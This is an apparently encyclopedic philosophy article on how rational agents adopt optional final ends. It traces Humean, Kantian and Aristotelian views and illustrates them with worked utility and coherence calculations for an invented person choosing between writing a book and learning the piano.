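# Choosing Final Ends: How Rational Agents Adopt Optional Projects, and Whether Reason Governs the Choice

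## What is a discretionary final end, and what is the dispute about?

Practical reason is the human capacity to work out by reflection what to do. Few philosophers doubt that people use it to find means. For example, a person who wants to reach Lisbon by Friday can reason about trains and flights. The dispute is over ends, the things for whose sake people look for means. Some philosophers hold that people can reason about which ends to have, while others hold that desire supplies the ends and reasoning starts only afterwards. Bertrand Russell took the second view in 1954, when he wrote that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". Schmidtz opens *Choosing Ends* with this remark in order to contest it.

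Whether reason governs the choice of ends is hardest to settle for projects that neither morality nor prudence demands, such as writing a book, learning an instrument, having children or changing career. Such a project is a discretionary final end. It is final because the person pursues it for its own sake, even if it also serves something else, and discretionary because reason permits but does not require it. People give large parts of their lives to these ends and often think for months before adopting one. It is unclear whether they spend those months reasoning about the end itself or only finding out what they already want.

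### Final, instrumental and constitutive ends

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant defines an end as an object of choice whose idea leads a person to act to produce it. Schmidtz defines ends more plainly as things that people do pursue, as opposed to things they ought to pursue. Neither definition requires an end to be good. A man who devotes ten years to ruining a former friend has an end, even if it is a foolish one.

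Schmidtz distinguishes three kinds of ends with the example of a person who wakes up wanting to run two miles. If she wants to run just to be out running, the run is a final end. If she runs to be healthy, it is an instrumental end, a means to something further that she might also reach another way. If she runs because she wants some aerobic exercise, it is a constitutive end, since running two miles is a way of exercising, not a means that brings about exercise later. Schmidtz also counts the parts of a larger undertaking as constitutive ends, such as putting on a tie as part of putting on a suit.

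A single run can fall under all of these headings. Someone who loves running and wants to stay healthy has an end that is both final and instrumental, so a final end can also be useful for something else.

It is easy to see how people reason about instrumental and constitutive ends. The runner can ask whether running really improves her health, or whether a gentle two miles really amounts to aerobic exercise. If she owns a stationary bicycle, she can ask which of the two is easier on her knees, which takes less time and whether the noise of the bicycle will wake the neighbours. If these considerations leave the options level, Schmidtz thinks that the best she can do is to pick one and get on with it. All of this criticism takes its standard from the further end, be it health or exercise. In so far as an end is final, there is no further end from which to take a standard, and Schmidtz concludes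 that its justification must be a different kind of story. (His own story turns on what he calls maieutic ends, which people achieve by coming to have other ends, as when someone who wants a career settles on medicine.)

"Final end" also has an older sense. Hill (2009) explains in *Happiness and Human Flourishing in Kant's Ethics* that Aristotle and his followers typically had in mind one final end for all human beings, a life of flourishing, and thought one could determine objectively what such a life was. In the sense used here, a person may have many final ends, and they may differ completely from her neighbour's.

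### Ends that reason requires and ends that it leaves open

According to Kant, some final ends are not optional. He regards two as duties, a person's own perfection and the happiness of other people. By perfection he means the cultivation of her abilities and of her will to do what is right. He excludes a person's own happiness because everyone wants it by nature, and he thinks duty constrains people to adopt ends reluctantly.

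Norms of prudence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes them, require people to respond to facts about what is good for them or promotes their well-being. Philosophers disagree about how much reason demands here. In *Reasonable Self-Interest*, Hill (2009) distinguishes two assumptions they make. The first is that reason requires each person to advance her own interest above all. The second is that reason requires her to develop a set of personal ends, which need not be self-interested, and to pursue them in an informed, efficient and coherent way. The second assumption leaves more to the person's discretion, but even the first leaves a good deal, because several quite different lives may serve someone's interest about equally well.

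In *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*, a Kantian account of optional ends, Reath says that a person adopts a required end rationally when she treats the considerations that make it required as her own reasons for adopting it. If she takes no interest in the end at all, she goes against reason. Optional ends do not fit this pattern, since no considerations make them required.

Required and discretionary ends are connected, since a required end can leave room that only discretionary ends fill. Kant's duty to cultivate one's abilities is an example. He holds that no principle of reason prescribes how far a person must go in this, and that differences in people's circumstances make the choice of which talent to develop very arbitrary. Someone who neglects all their talents therefore fails in a duty, but someone who neglects the violin for geology does not. Herman (2007), who also starts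 from Kant, goes further and argues that obligatory ends make practical reason a single whole, with morality present throughout everyday life. On that view, moral concerns bear even on how people spend their free evenings, when no duty requires a particular activity.

Morality also limits which ends are discretionary. A project that depends on defrauding one's relatives is not discretionary in the relevant sense, because reason does not permit it. A discretionary end can also become obligatory, as when someone promises a publisher a book she was previously free not to write.

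Within those limits, Reath's examples vary widely. Some are lighter, such as planning a trip down the Amazon, learning to bake bread, improving one's Italian or giving more time to the piano. Others shape a life, such as having children, ending a relationship or making a large change of career. According to Reath, people regard all of these ends as worthwhile and can explain their appeal. They choose them out of interest, for example because the activity is enjoyable or meets a personal need. Once chosen, such an end gives a person reasons to arrange her other choices around it for some time. Ordering tea instead of coffee does none of this, so it falls outside the discussion.

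Such a wide range of ends is hard for any single theory to cover. Ullmann-Margalit (1985) argues in *Opting* that the prevailing theory of decision applies mainly to medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. By big decisions she means private ones that transform the person who makes them, as having a child can but learning to bake bread usually doesn't.

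### What it is to set an end

Kantians speak of "setting" an end, which suggests that a person decides on it at a particular moment. Sometimes people do, as when a researcher who wants something new decides to take up an entirely different line of work. But Reath concedes that the word is artificial and that it is perhaps more common to fall into an end. A man who occasionally goes walking with friends might begin to keep his Sundays free for it and find after some years that walking has become one of the things he lives for, though he never chose it on any particular day. An intermediate case is a person who notices that an activity has come to matter to her and decides to take it more seriously.

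Reath uses "setting an end" to cover both consciously adopting an end and endorsing one that may already guide a person's choices. So if the walker drifted into an end, he can still set it by affirming it once he notices it. Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes opting, her term for deliberately making a big decision, from drifting and conversion. If only opting counted as setting an end, a theory of how people set ends would leave out many of the ends that matter most to them.

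Kant adds that other people can force someone to perform actions that serve an end, but they cannot force her to have the end. Parents can make a child practise scales for an hour a day, but they cannot make her pursue piano playing for its own sake.

### Mara's choice and the puzzle

In an invented case, Mara has her evenings free for the first time in years. She could write a book or take up the piano seriously, but she doesn't have time for both. She would do either for its own sake. She owes neither to anyone, and her health, income and friendships would fare about as well either way. She can say what draws her to each. The book would let her work out a subject she has long had in mind, and the piano would let her make music she has so far only listened to.

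All parties to the dispute agree that she can do a good deal of reasoning about her choice. She can find out what each project involves, perhaps learning that a draft would take two years and that her building forbids music after nine. She can work out means, such as a teacher or a quiet room. She can also check her ends for consistency, which is how she knows that she must choose. She then has two feasible and consistent plans for her life, one with the book and one with the piano, and nothing in her reasoning so far settles which to adopt.

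Rational choice theory, the formal account of choice that economists use, does not obviously help Mara. In its usual form, it recommends the action that best advances an agent's whole set of ends, given how strongly she prefers each outcome and how likely she thinks it is. To apply it, Mara would already need to know how much the book matters to her compared with the piano, which is a large part of what she is trying to decide. The theory also provides no way to judge whether an end is worth having. Schmidtz cites the philosopher Resnik, who says bluntly that individual decision theory draws no distinction, moral or rational, between the goals of being a sadist and being a missionary.

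Reath presents the puzzle as a challenge to Kantians, who describe the capacity to set ends as a rational one. Most of them agree that reason requires no final end outside morality. But if reason does not prescribe the book or the piano, then it seems that Mara's desires, or her interests more broadly, must set the end for her. She would still use reason to find means and keep her ends consistent, but a present-day follower of Hume can accept both of those roles. What could reason contribute to the adoption of the end itself?

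### Three answers

Humeans answer that final ends come from desire and that reason has no standard for assessing them as final ends. Reflection can correct Mara's beliefs about the two projects and help her imagine them accurately, but in the end she learns from it only how strongly she wants each.

Rational intuitionists hold that some ends are worth choosing independently of anyone's desires or deliberation, and that we use reason to discover which. If writing a good book is one of them, Mara has reason to appreciate its value even in a year when writing doesn't appeal to her.

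On the Kantian procedural answer, which Reath develops from an essay by Hill, reason constrains how we deliberate without singling out any end as worth having. One such constraint is that Mara should be able to justify her choice to herself both now and later. Reath adds that by committing herself to an end, she gives herself a further reason to pursue it.

All three parties can agree that Mara is free to choose either project. An intuitionist need only say that both are worthwhile, and Reath allows that on an intuitionist view it may make sense to adopt a worthwhile end only if it engages you. The parties disagree about where the worth of an end comes from. In the introduction to their collection *Ethics and Practical Reason*, Cullity and Gaut (1997) distinguish views on which value exists prior to rational choice, so that reason has to recognise it, from views on which being valuable consists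 in being what someone would rationally choose. They put Aristotelians in the first group, where the intuitionists in this debate also belong. Kantians are in the second group, and so are most present-day Humeans, who tend to explain what is valuable for a person by what she would value after rational reflection.

In a separate dispute, Humeans hold that all of a person's reasons depend on the motives she actually has, and Kantians deny this. Their views on discretionary ends are closer than this suggests. Reath accepts that Mara's attraction to the piano is rooted in desire and interest, but he denies that her desires settle how much weight that attraction deserves. Pendlebury, in *The Kantian's Desire*, defends a similar position about desires in general, arguing that even if a desire originates outside reason, reason gives the desire its bearing on deliberation.

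In practice, the views differ over which mistakes Mara can make. A Humean can tell her that she has misjudged the hours, that she has overlooked a conflict with something else she wants, or that she wants the standing of an author more than she wants to write. If she has made none of these errors and settles on the book, an intuitionist thinks she may still be wrong, because the book may not be worth two years of anyone's evenings. Reath agrees that she may be wrong, but he thinks her mistake would be to rely on reasons that could not survive her own scrutiny over time, giving due weight to the judgement of others.

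## Does desire pick our ends and leave reason only the means?

The short list of mistakes that a Humean can find in Mara's choice comes from *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). There Hume attacks the common idea that people act well when their reason defeats their passions. By passions he means desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger. He gives two arguments, one about what moves people to act and one about what can be true or false.

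### Hume's arguments

The argument about motivation runs as follows.

1. People reason in two ways. They work out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or they learn from experience what causes what.
2. Mathematics alone moves nobody to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts or go to market.
3. Knowledge of causes moves nobody who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect.
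4. So reason alone cannot produce an action.
5. Only an impulse in the opposite direction can hold back a passion, and whatever could supply that impulse could also have produced an action by itself.
6. So reason alone cannot oppose a passion either.

Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He then supports this with the argument about truth.

1. Something can be contrary to reason only if it represents the world and can therefore fail to match it.
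2. A passion represents nothing. A man's anger is no more a copy of something else than his height is.
3. So no passion is contrary to reason.

Hume allows us to call a desire unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person chooses means that will not work. Even then, he thinks, the fault lies in the judgement. A man who wants a fruit for its taste stops wanting it once he learns that it tastes bad. Without such an error, Hume thinks it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or a lesser good to one that the person admits is greater. On this view, reason does not require even prudence. If Mara believed that the piano would be better for her and still felt more drawn to the book, Hume would not call her choice unreasonable.

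The argument about motivation depends heavily on its first premise. If reasoning consists only of mathematics and the study of causes, it is no surprise that reasoning motivates nobody. Kantians think that reason also includes principles about how to choose, and the argument gives them no independent reason to abandon this view.

The doubtful premise in the argument about truth is that passions represent nothing. Mara's wish to play the piano is about the piano, whereas her height is not about anything. A Humean can repair the premise by saying that the wish has an object but does not describe how things are. If Mara cannot yet play, her wish is unfulfilled, not false. Philosophers, even Kantians, still disagree about whether this is all there is to a desire. Pendlebury discusses critics who object to picturing desires as brute impulses, foreign to a person's own reason, because such impulses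 could not serve even as provisional reasons. If Mara's attraction to the piano includes a view of playing as worthwhile, that view could be mistaken.

### From Hume to rational choice theory

Bertrand Russell agreed with Hume that reason has nothing to do with the choice of ends, but in the same passage he defines "reason" as choosing the right means to an end that one wishes to achieve. His claim is trivially true under that definition, so it gives Hume's view no independent support. Someone who thinks that people reason about ends will reject the definition.

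The usual name for the resulting position is instrumentalism. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines it as the doctrine that the choice of means can be more or less rational but ends themselves cannot. Rational choice theory gives this doctrine a mathematical form. In the version that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, a rational agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

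- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that she ranks level with B.
- Independence: if she prefers one gamble to another, she still does when both are mixed in the same proportion with some third outcome.

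If her preferences satisfy all four, one can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Suppose Mara gives a finished book a utility of 1 and having nothing to show for her evenings a utility of 0. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the fixed points on a thermometer. To find the utility of playing the piano well, she asks what chance of a finished book (with nothing to show otherwise) she would think exactly as good as playing well for certain. If she answers 70 per cent, playing well has a utility of 0.7. She also estimates that she has an 80 per cent chance of finishing the book and a 90 per cent chance of learning to play well. The book then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 =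 0.8 and the piano 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so she should write the book. If she had answered 90 per cent instead, the piano would have an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and she should buy a piano.

The recommendation depends on whether she answers 70 or 90, and none of the axioms determines her answer. They constrain how her preferences fit together, not what she prefers. She can be selfish or generous, and she need not care about pleasure. Hume's man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched can satisfy all four axioms.

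The axioms do forbid some combinations of preferences. Mara cannot prefer the book to the piano, the piano to geology and geology to the book. But she could reply that taking up geology when she might have written a book is a different outcome from taking it up when she might have played the piano. Described that way, her preferences are not circular. Rejecting this reply requires a judgement about which differences between outcomes are worth caring about, which is already a judgement about the content of preferences. In another respect, the axioms are more demanding than Hume's view, because completeness requires Mara to have a ranking of the book and the piano, and she may not have one.

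So the theory does not distinguish Resnik's sadist from his missionary, and *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* adds that the theory leaves people no rational way to revise their ends in light of a different conception of the good. This counts against the view that practical reason consists only of consistency and good means, but not against the theory as an account of consistency.

### Williams and the motivational set

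Most philosophers who side with Hume today defend a broader view. The most influential modern version comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. In *Internal and External Reasons*, Williams (1981) starts from a crude model, on which a person has a reason to do something if and only if it would serve one of her desires. He calls this model "sub-Humean" because Hume's own views were more complex, and he tries to improve it.

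Williams's first correction deals with false belief. A man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. His desire and his belief explain why he mixes the petrol with tonic, but Williams says he has no reason to drink it, though he thinks he does. People can also have reasons they don't know about. If Mara's local library lends out practice rooms, she may have a reason to go there even before she learns about them.

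Williams then widens the starting point from a list of desires to the agent's "subjective motivational set", which also includes her loyalties, habits of evaluation, patterns of emotional response and the projects she is committed to. None of these need be selfish. In the wording he later preferred, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her from this set to that action. Reasons that meet this condition are called internal. An external reason would be one that a person had whatever her motivations were.

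The most important question for the choice of ends is what counts as a deliberative route. Williams thinks that merely finding out that one thing causes another is not practical reasoning. His examples of practical reasoning include finding the most pleasant or economical way to satisfy a desire, working out an order in which several desires can be satisfied, and deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more to the person deliberating. He adds that she can do this weighing without assuming that all her aims yield different amounts of one common good. She can also decide what would count as getting what she wants, as when people who want an entertaining evening decide what would make it entertaining.

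Imagination can add desires to the set or remove them. Someone may lose her desire for a thing once she pictures it in enough detail, or come to want something that had never occurred to her. Williams refuses to say exactly where this kind of deliberation stops, and holds that there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. He regards this vagueness as a merit because he thinks practical reasoning is vague in the same way.

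All this lets Mara do much more than look for a piano teacher. She might notice that the piano could wait the two years a draft would take. She might find that singing in a choir on Thursdays would satisfy her wish to make music and leave her other evenings free. Or she might picture rewriting a chapter for the fourth time and discover that she only liked the thought of having written a book. She would then have lost a final end by thinking about it. So although Williams counts as a follower of Hume, his view does not fit the slogan that desire picks the ends and reason only finds the means.

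The surviving part of Hume's view is that deliberation must start from something the agent already cares about. Williams defends this claim with a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family tell him that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams argues that the family tradition could be a reason for Owen to enlist only if it could explain his enlisting. It could do that only if Owen came to believe it was a reason and so acquired a new motive. A defender of external reasons, which don't depend on the agent's existing motives, needs Owen to reach this belief by deliberating correctly, not by giving in to moving speeches. But Owen has no existing motive from which such deliberation could start, and if he had one, the reason would be internal. Williams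 concludes that the family may call Owen inconsiderate, or say that things would be better if he enlisted, but that calling him irrational is "bluff".

This argument settles little for Mara, because she is already drawn to both projects. More depends on what makes a route from motive to action "sound". Williams needs some routes to be sound and others not, and it is fair to ask whether desire can supply that distinction. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* observes that one could reject Williams's doctrine without taking any stand on external reasons, by showing that its own notion of a rationally sound route undermines it.

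### Can reason move anyone by itself?

Christine Korsgaard, an American Kantian, argues in *Skepticism about practical reason* (1996) that Humeans take two doubts about reason in the wrong order. Content scepticism is doubt about whether principles of reason give any substantive guidance on what to choose. Motivational scepticism is doubt about whether reason can move people to act. She claims that motivational scepticism always depends on content scepticism for its force.

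Paul Russell, a critic of Korsgaard's argument, explains in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* that she accepts that a reason must be able to move people, but only in so far as they are rational. People are not always rational, and rage, grief or illness can stop a person from acting on a reason she recognises, even a reason to take the obvious means to something she wants. Suppose Mara has decided to write the book and has a free evening and a desk, but for a month does not write a line. On Hume's account, she must want the book less than she thought, or want something else more. Korsgaard thinks there is another possibility, "true irrationality", in which Mara wants the book, sees what she has to do and fails to respond.

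If that can happen with means, a consideration may still be a reason for someone even when it fails to move her. So if reason has principles that go beyond finding means, rational people will be able to act on them, and the fact that some people are unmoved by them does not rule them out. The first question is whether any such principles exist. Korsgaard replies to Williams that the capacity to act on principles of reason may itself belong to every rational being's motivational set.

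Williams had considered a similar reply, that every rational agent has a general disposition to do what he believes there is reason to do. He thought this only postponed the difficulty, because it does not explain what someone believes when he believes there is a reason for him to act.

Paul Russell also objects that Korsgaard never explains how reason moves anyone. He imagines someone who claims that cold flames can set things alight. Asked how, this person answers that flames must ignite whatever is flammable, and that anything they fail to ignite is damp or not flammable. Korsgaard compares being moved by a reason to being convinced by a sound argument, which seems to need no special mechanism. Russell thinks the comparison fails because a belief does not have to set a body in motion. He claims to have shown only that motivational scepticism is a separate problem that Kantians still need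 to answer, not that Hume was right.

Russell's objection seems fair, but it matters less for discretionary ends than for morality. A moral principle may have to move someone who has no wish to comply. Mara already has motives for both the book and the piano, so a rule for deliberating between them only has to affect how much she lets each motive count. For discretionary ends, then, Korsgaard is right that one must first find out whether there is any rational standard for ends. But her argument is conditional and does not supply such a standard.

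In later work she tries to supply part of one. According to Kong's *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* (2012), Korsgaard argues that the rule of taking the means to one's ends binds a person only if she can regard those ends as ones there is reason to have. If so, nobody can accept reasoning about means and reject reasoning about ends. Kong, who also writes as an interpreter of Kant, disagrees, arguing that norms for choosing means are independent of moral ones. She borrows G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who has decided to kill someone and seems in some way committed to the means, however vile the end. The example makes it hard to conclude so quickly that a person bound to take the means must see reason to have the end. Similarly, Mara can reproach herself for a wasted evening without first establishing that her book is worth writing.

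### Which desires count?

A more direct challenge starts from the fact that Humeans already disregard some desires. Williams gives no weight to the desire to drink what turns out to be petrol. Fehige suggests, roughly, that something is dear to a person if fully representing it to herself would please her. But he recognizes that Mary might be enthusiastic only because someone has given her a drug, or because she is half asleep and daydreaming. He excludes such cases by asking how she would feel in a cool hour, when she is sober, awake and undisturbed. He says that nothing prevents him from adjusting the notion of desire to suit its role in a theory of rationality.

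This frankness exposes him to an objection that Kantians can take from Hill and Reath. They hold that some desires have no weight as reasons, so a person needs a standard for telling which ones do. Reath finds this standard in the constraints on deliberation, such as being able to justify the choice to oneself. A Humean who trusts the sober Mary over the drugged one also seems to be using a standard. Mary's enthusiasm while drugged is as real as her coolness the next morning, so the strength of her feelings cannot explain why her attitude in the morning should settle the choice.

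A Humean may answer that the standard is a norm for belief. Smith describes this strategy in *Reason and Desire*: list the ways in which norms for belief let us criticize someone's desires, and hope that the list is complete. The petrol case fits easily, and so does some of Fehige's daydreaming, insofar as Mary is not picturing the thing accurately. But a drug could make Mary enthusiastic without changing any of her beliefs. Or suppose that part of Mara's wish to write is a wish to make an old rival feel small. If she knows that she wants this, and still wants it when she pictures his face accurately, norms for belief give her no ground to discount the wish.

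The Humean's better reply is that the standard is itself a desire. Mara does not want to be a spiteful person, and she wants a project that will still make sense to her in ten years. When she disregards the rival, these desires prevail over her spite. Hume also explains why this feels like reason. Some passions, such as kindness to children or a general liking for what is good, are so calm that people notice them only by their effects and mistake them for reason. When calm passions prevail over violent ones, he says, people call it strength of mind.

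*The Problem of Rational Final Ends* raises a difficulty for such views when it discusses Harry Frankfurt, who assesses desires by further desires about them. If Mara's desire not to be spiteful has the authority to judge her spite, where does that authority come from? A still higher desire would raise the same question, and stopping at any particular level looks arbitrary. The Humean can decline to look for authority and say that deliberation stops at whatever Mara cares about most steadily. That is a believable account of how people make up their minds, but it implies that if she cared most steadily about humiliating the rival, she would be making no mistake in choosing the book for that reason.

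Gary Watson treats reason as a source of value separate from desire, but *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* objects that this leaves open which of the two should take precedence.

Most people want to be able to justify their choices to themselves, so the two sides will usually agree on what Mara should think about. They disagree over someone who lacks that desire, such as a man who spends his evenings copying out old telephone directories. He does not enjoy it, it serves no purpose, and he has no wish to be able to explain it, even to himself. But he wants to do it more steadily than he wants anything else, and he has all his facts right. A Humean may find him sad or baffling but has no ground for calling him irrational. A Kantian thinks he has left out something that choosing an end requires, and can add, with Korsgaard, that the requirement still applies to him even though he is indifferent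 to it.

To support this criticism, the Kantian must show that the requirement is part of deliberating about ends, whatever a person wants. Reath claims this when he says that the constraints are internal to the aims of such deliberation. The Humean, in turn, must explain why norms for belief bind people regardless of their desires when norms for ends cannot, since he holds that someone who believes against the evidence is unreasonable even if they don't care about the truth. The natural explanation is Hume's premise about representation, that beliefs can be false but desires cannot.

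## Can reasoning shape a final end and fit it to the others?

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle remarks that people deliberate not about ends but about what promotes them. A doctor, he says, does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to convince his audience. Taken at face value, the remark places him close to Hume, but many philosophers who think that people do reason about ends regard themselves as Aristotle's followers. Some of them find in this passage an explanation of how such reasoning works. They hold that a final end usually starts out vague, and that a person can reason about what it should consist of even if it serves no further end.

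### Aristotle on deliberating about ends

This reading depends on the Greek phrase that translators often render as "means". The phrase more literally refers to things that lead toward an end or have to do with it, which could include deciding what the end amounts to. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, reports that scholars widely accept some version of this reading, although she rejects it. Its defenders point out that for Aristotle happiness, or flourishing, consists of many goods, such as health, friendship, honour and virtue, so someone who deliberates about these is deliberating about the content of her ultimate end. They add that a doctor who takes healing for granted today must once have deliberated about whether to become a doctor.

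David Wiggins defended the reading in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975–6). Outside technical matters, he says, a person typically starts with a very vague description of what she wants, such as a satisfying profession or an amusing evening. Her problem is to find a version of it that is both good enough and achievable, rather than to discover what would cause it. She can't look for means until she has found one. Aurel Kolnai had already attacked the face-value view in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1961–2). As Thagard and Millgram (1995) explain in *Inference to the Best Plan*, Kolnai noticed that people have many goals at once, some compatible and others in conflict. A person with many goals has no single given end from which to start looking for means.

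Cammack objects that the specification reading erases the distinction it starts from, between an end and the things that lead toward it. If settling what counts as the end is one of the things that lead toward it, it is unclear what deliberating about the end itself would be, or why Aristotle repeats the distinction in several works. She also notes that when Aristotle inquires into happiness, he writes of searching for it, examining it or defining it, and never uses his verb for deliberating. In her view, he thinks people can reason about ends but not deliberate about them, because deliberation is only the part of reasoning that deals with practical matters within a person's own power. Nobody can change the fact that human beings aim at flourishing, so nobody deliberates about it, though philosophers can still work out what flourishing is.

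Even on Cammack's interpretation, Mara has plenty to deliberate about. Aristotle assigns most ends to actions and crafts, and the only ends he assigns to human beings as such are flourishing and its parts. For Mara, writing a book would count as a means to these, so she can deliberate about it. Cammack's objection to Wiggins's own theory matters more. She argues that words have their meanings for a whole community, so there is no such thing as what counts as an amusing evening *for me*. A trip to the pub, a game of pool and a night of television are three possible means to an amusing evening, and someone can turn one down without defining anything.

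She is right that no definition is needed. But "means" is a poor word for the trip to the pub because the trip, if it goes well, is the amusing evening rather than a cause of one later. Schmidtz would call it a constitutive end. Wiggins can therefore leave out what words mean and say only that people have to choose what their vague ends will consist of, and that this is not a search for causes.

Cammack's other worry is harder to answer. She thinks deliberation is rational only if it eventually reaches something the deliberator did not choose. If Mara could have specified her end in any number of ways, and only her wishes decided among them, this looks like Hume's view again. So anyone who says that people reason when they specify their ends must explain what makes one specification better than another.

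### Richardson's method

In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), the American philosopher Henry Richardson asks how a person can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily. He answers that she should specify it in the way that makes all her ends fit together best. Suppose Mara's interest in the book and the piano comes from a vague wish to be good at one thing. The method then works roughly as follows.

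1. She starts from the vague end. "Be good at one thing" is too indeterminate to act on.
2. She proposes specifications of it, such as writing a history of her town that its residents would enjoy, or playing the piano well enough to accompany singers.
3. She considers how each specification fits the other things she cares about, and provisionally chooses the one that fits best.
4. If even the best one fits badly, she revises it or revises one of the other ends, and compares them again.

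Fit is more than consistency. Both of Mara's plans are consistent, but one may support more of the rest of her life. She doesn't need a complete list of her ends before she starts deliberating. Richardson borrows from Aristotle's account of practical wisdom the idea that a trained perception of a situation makes a person aware of the ends that bear on it. Mara may not realise how much she values quiet evenings with her family until she imagines practising scales through them.

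The fourth step answers the objection that people cannot deliberate about ends because they deliberate from them. Garver's review of Richardson's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends* gives the example of someone who starts out wanting to be a doctor, but the more she learns about being a doctor, the more law school appeals to her. Deliberating from her end led her to give it up.

Wanting to be good at one thing does not entail wanting to write a local history, so the specification does not follow from the vague end. Richardson accepts this, but in *Practical coherence* (1994), a chapter of his book, he argues that when a step does not follow deductively from one norm, a person's other norms can still support it. Mara's conviction that somebody should record what the older residents remember, and her belief that she works best alone, might each give the history some support, though neither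 would be enough by itself.

### Making "fit" exact

So far "fit" is a metaphor. Richardson holds that practical reasoning "cannot be usefully formalized" as having a logic of its own, but others have tried to make coherence precise. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, begin with a finite set of elements. Two elements that support each other have a positive constraint between them, and two that conflict have a negative one. Each constraint has a numerical weight that expresses its strength. The task is to divide the elements into an accepted set and a rejected set.

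- A division satisfies a positive constraint if it puts both elements on the same side.
- A division satisfies a negative constraint if it puts them on different sides.
- The coherence of a division, W, is the sum of the weights of all the constraints it satisfies.

The most coherent division is the one with the highest W. It need not satisfy every constraint, since that may be impossible.

Thagard and Millgram apply the same idea to decisions, with actions and goals as the elements. Two elements have a positive constraint between them if one helps to achieve the other, and a negative constraint if they are difficult or impossible to combine. Thagard and Millgram offer the theory as an alternative to instrumentalism because it evaluates goals along with actions.

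To apply this to Mara, suppose that she firmly accepts two ends, being good at one thing and having time with her family. The book supports being good at one thing with a weight of 3, and the piano supports it with a weight of 2, because she has further to go as a pianist. The book and the piano conflict with a weight of 4, since she has time for only one. The piano also conflicts slightly with family time, with a weight of 1. Her building forbids music after nine, so she would have to practise while everyone is at home, whereas she could write after the others have gone to bed. With two ends already accepted, she has four possibilities. (A minus sign marks a conflict, and a division that satisfies it gains its weight.)

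| Mara accepts | Book and good at one thing (+3) | Piano and good at one thing (+2) | Book and piano (−4) | Piano and family time (−1) | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book only | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Piano only | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On these weights, she should write the book. The conflict between the projects adds 4 whichever one she chooses, so it rules out doing both but does not favour either. The other constraints favour the book, which gains 3 + 1 from them, while the piano gains 2.

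Specifying an end can also change the model's answer. Suppose Mara's daughter plays the flute, and Mara thinks of specifying the piano project as playing duets with her. The piano would then support family time instead of competing with it, say with a weight of 2. The piano alone now scores 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, while the book alone scores 3 + 4 = 7. Doing both also scores 7, and doing neither scores 0. Mara has found a better version of one of her projects without coming to care more about music or her family.

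The model cannot find that version for her. Thagard and Millgram describe an academic torn between teaching and research who decides to write a book based on a course she often teaches, which serves both goals. Once she has thought of the book, their model can represent how it brings her goals together, but they admit that it does not address how new goals come up. The person deliberating must still do the inventive part of Richardson's method, which is proposing specifications.

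Comparing every possible division also becomes impractical as the number of elements grows. A set of 100 elements can be divided in more than 10³⁰ ways, and Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that no efficient method can always find the best one, given a widely held assumption in computer science. Some efficient methods find good approximations, and one guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the highest possible W. A much simpler method is to take the elements one at a time and put each on whichever side satisfies more weight so far. Thagard and Verbeurgt do not recommend it, but they suspect it describes how people sometimes think.

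Under the original weights, Mara would do well with this shortcut if she thought of the book first, because she would accept it and then reject the piano. If she thought of the piano first, she would accept it, because its support for being good at one thing (2) outweighs its conflict with family time (1). Accepting the book would then add 3 and rejecting it would add 4, so she would reject it and end up with a total of 6 instead of 8. She would have chosen the less coherent end only because it occurred to her first, even though she had no false beliefs about either project.

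### Do the weights only measure desire?

A Humean can accept all of this and ask where the numbers come from. They partly represent facts, such as how far writing a book would make Mara good at something, but how much it matters to be good at one thing is not a fact of that kind. Thagard and Millgram allow that some goals have priority for reasons unrelated to coherence, including biological needs, indoctrination and social comparison. Fehige measures the strength of a desire by how much joy the thought of its object would give a person under suitable conditions. Mara's weights might record only how strong her desires are in this sense.

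In Thagard and Millgram's own example, the recommended choice depends on these priorities. Howard, a decision theorist, has a job offer from a more prestigious university. Their computer program favoured taking the job when they gave equal intrinsic importance to advancing scientific understanding, his family's happiness and his own happiness. It favoured staying when they treated his and his family's comfort as intrinsically desirable. Coherence does not determine which of these two descriptions of his goals Howard ought to accept.

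Even more awkwardly, the definition of W implies that if Mara swapped her accepted and rejected ends, every constraint she had satisfied would still be satisfied, because elements on the same side would stay together and elements on different sides would stay apart. So unless she held fixed some ends she had already accepted, she could also score 8 on the original weights by taking up the piano, rejecting the book, and giving up both being good at one thing and spending time with her family.

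In *How to Make Decisions*, Thagard (2001) stresses that a goal's importance can change in his model. Students may at first think they most want to have fun at the weekend, then realise that fun matters less because it conflicts with studying for an exam and saving for tuition. This is a real change in their priorities, but it happens because they also care about passing the exam and paying the fees. A Humean would describe it as some desires prevailing over another.

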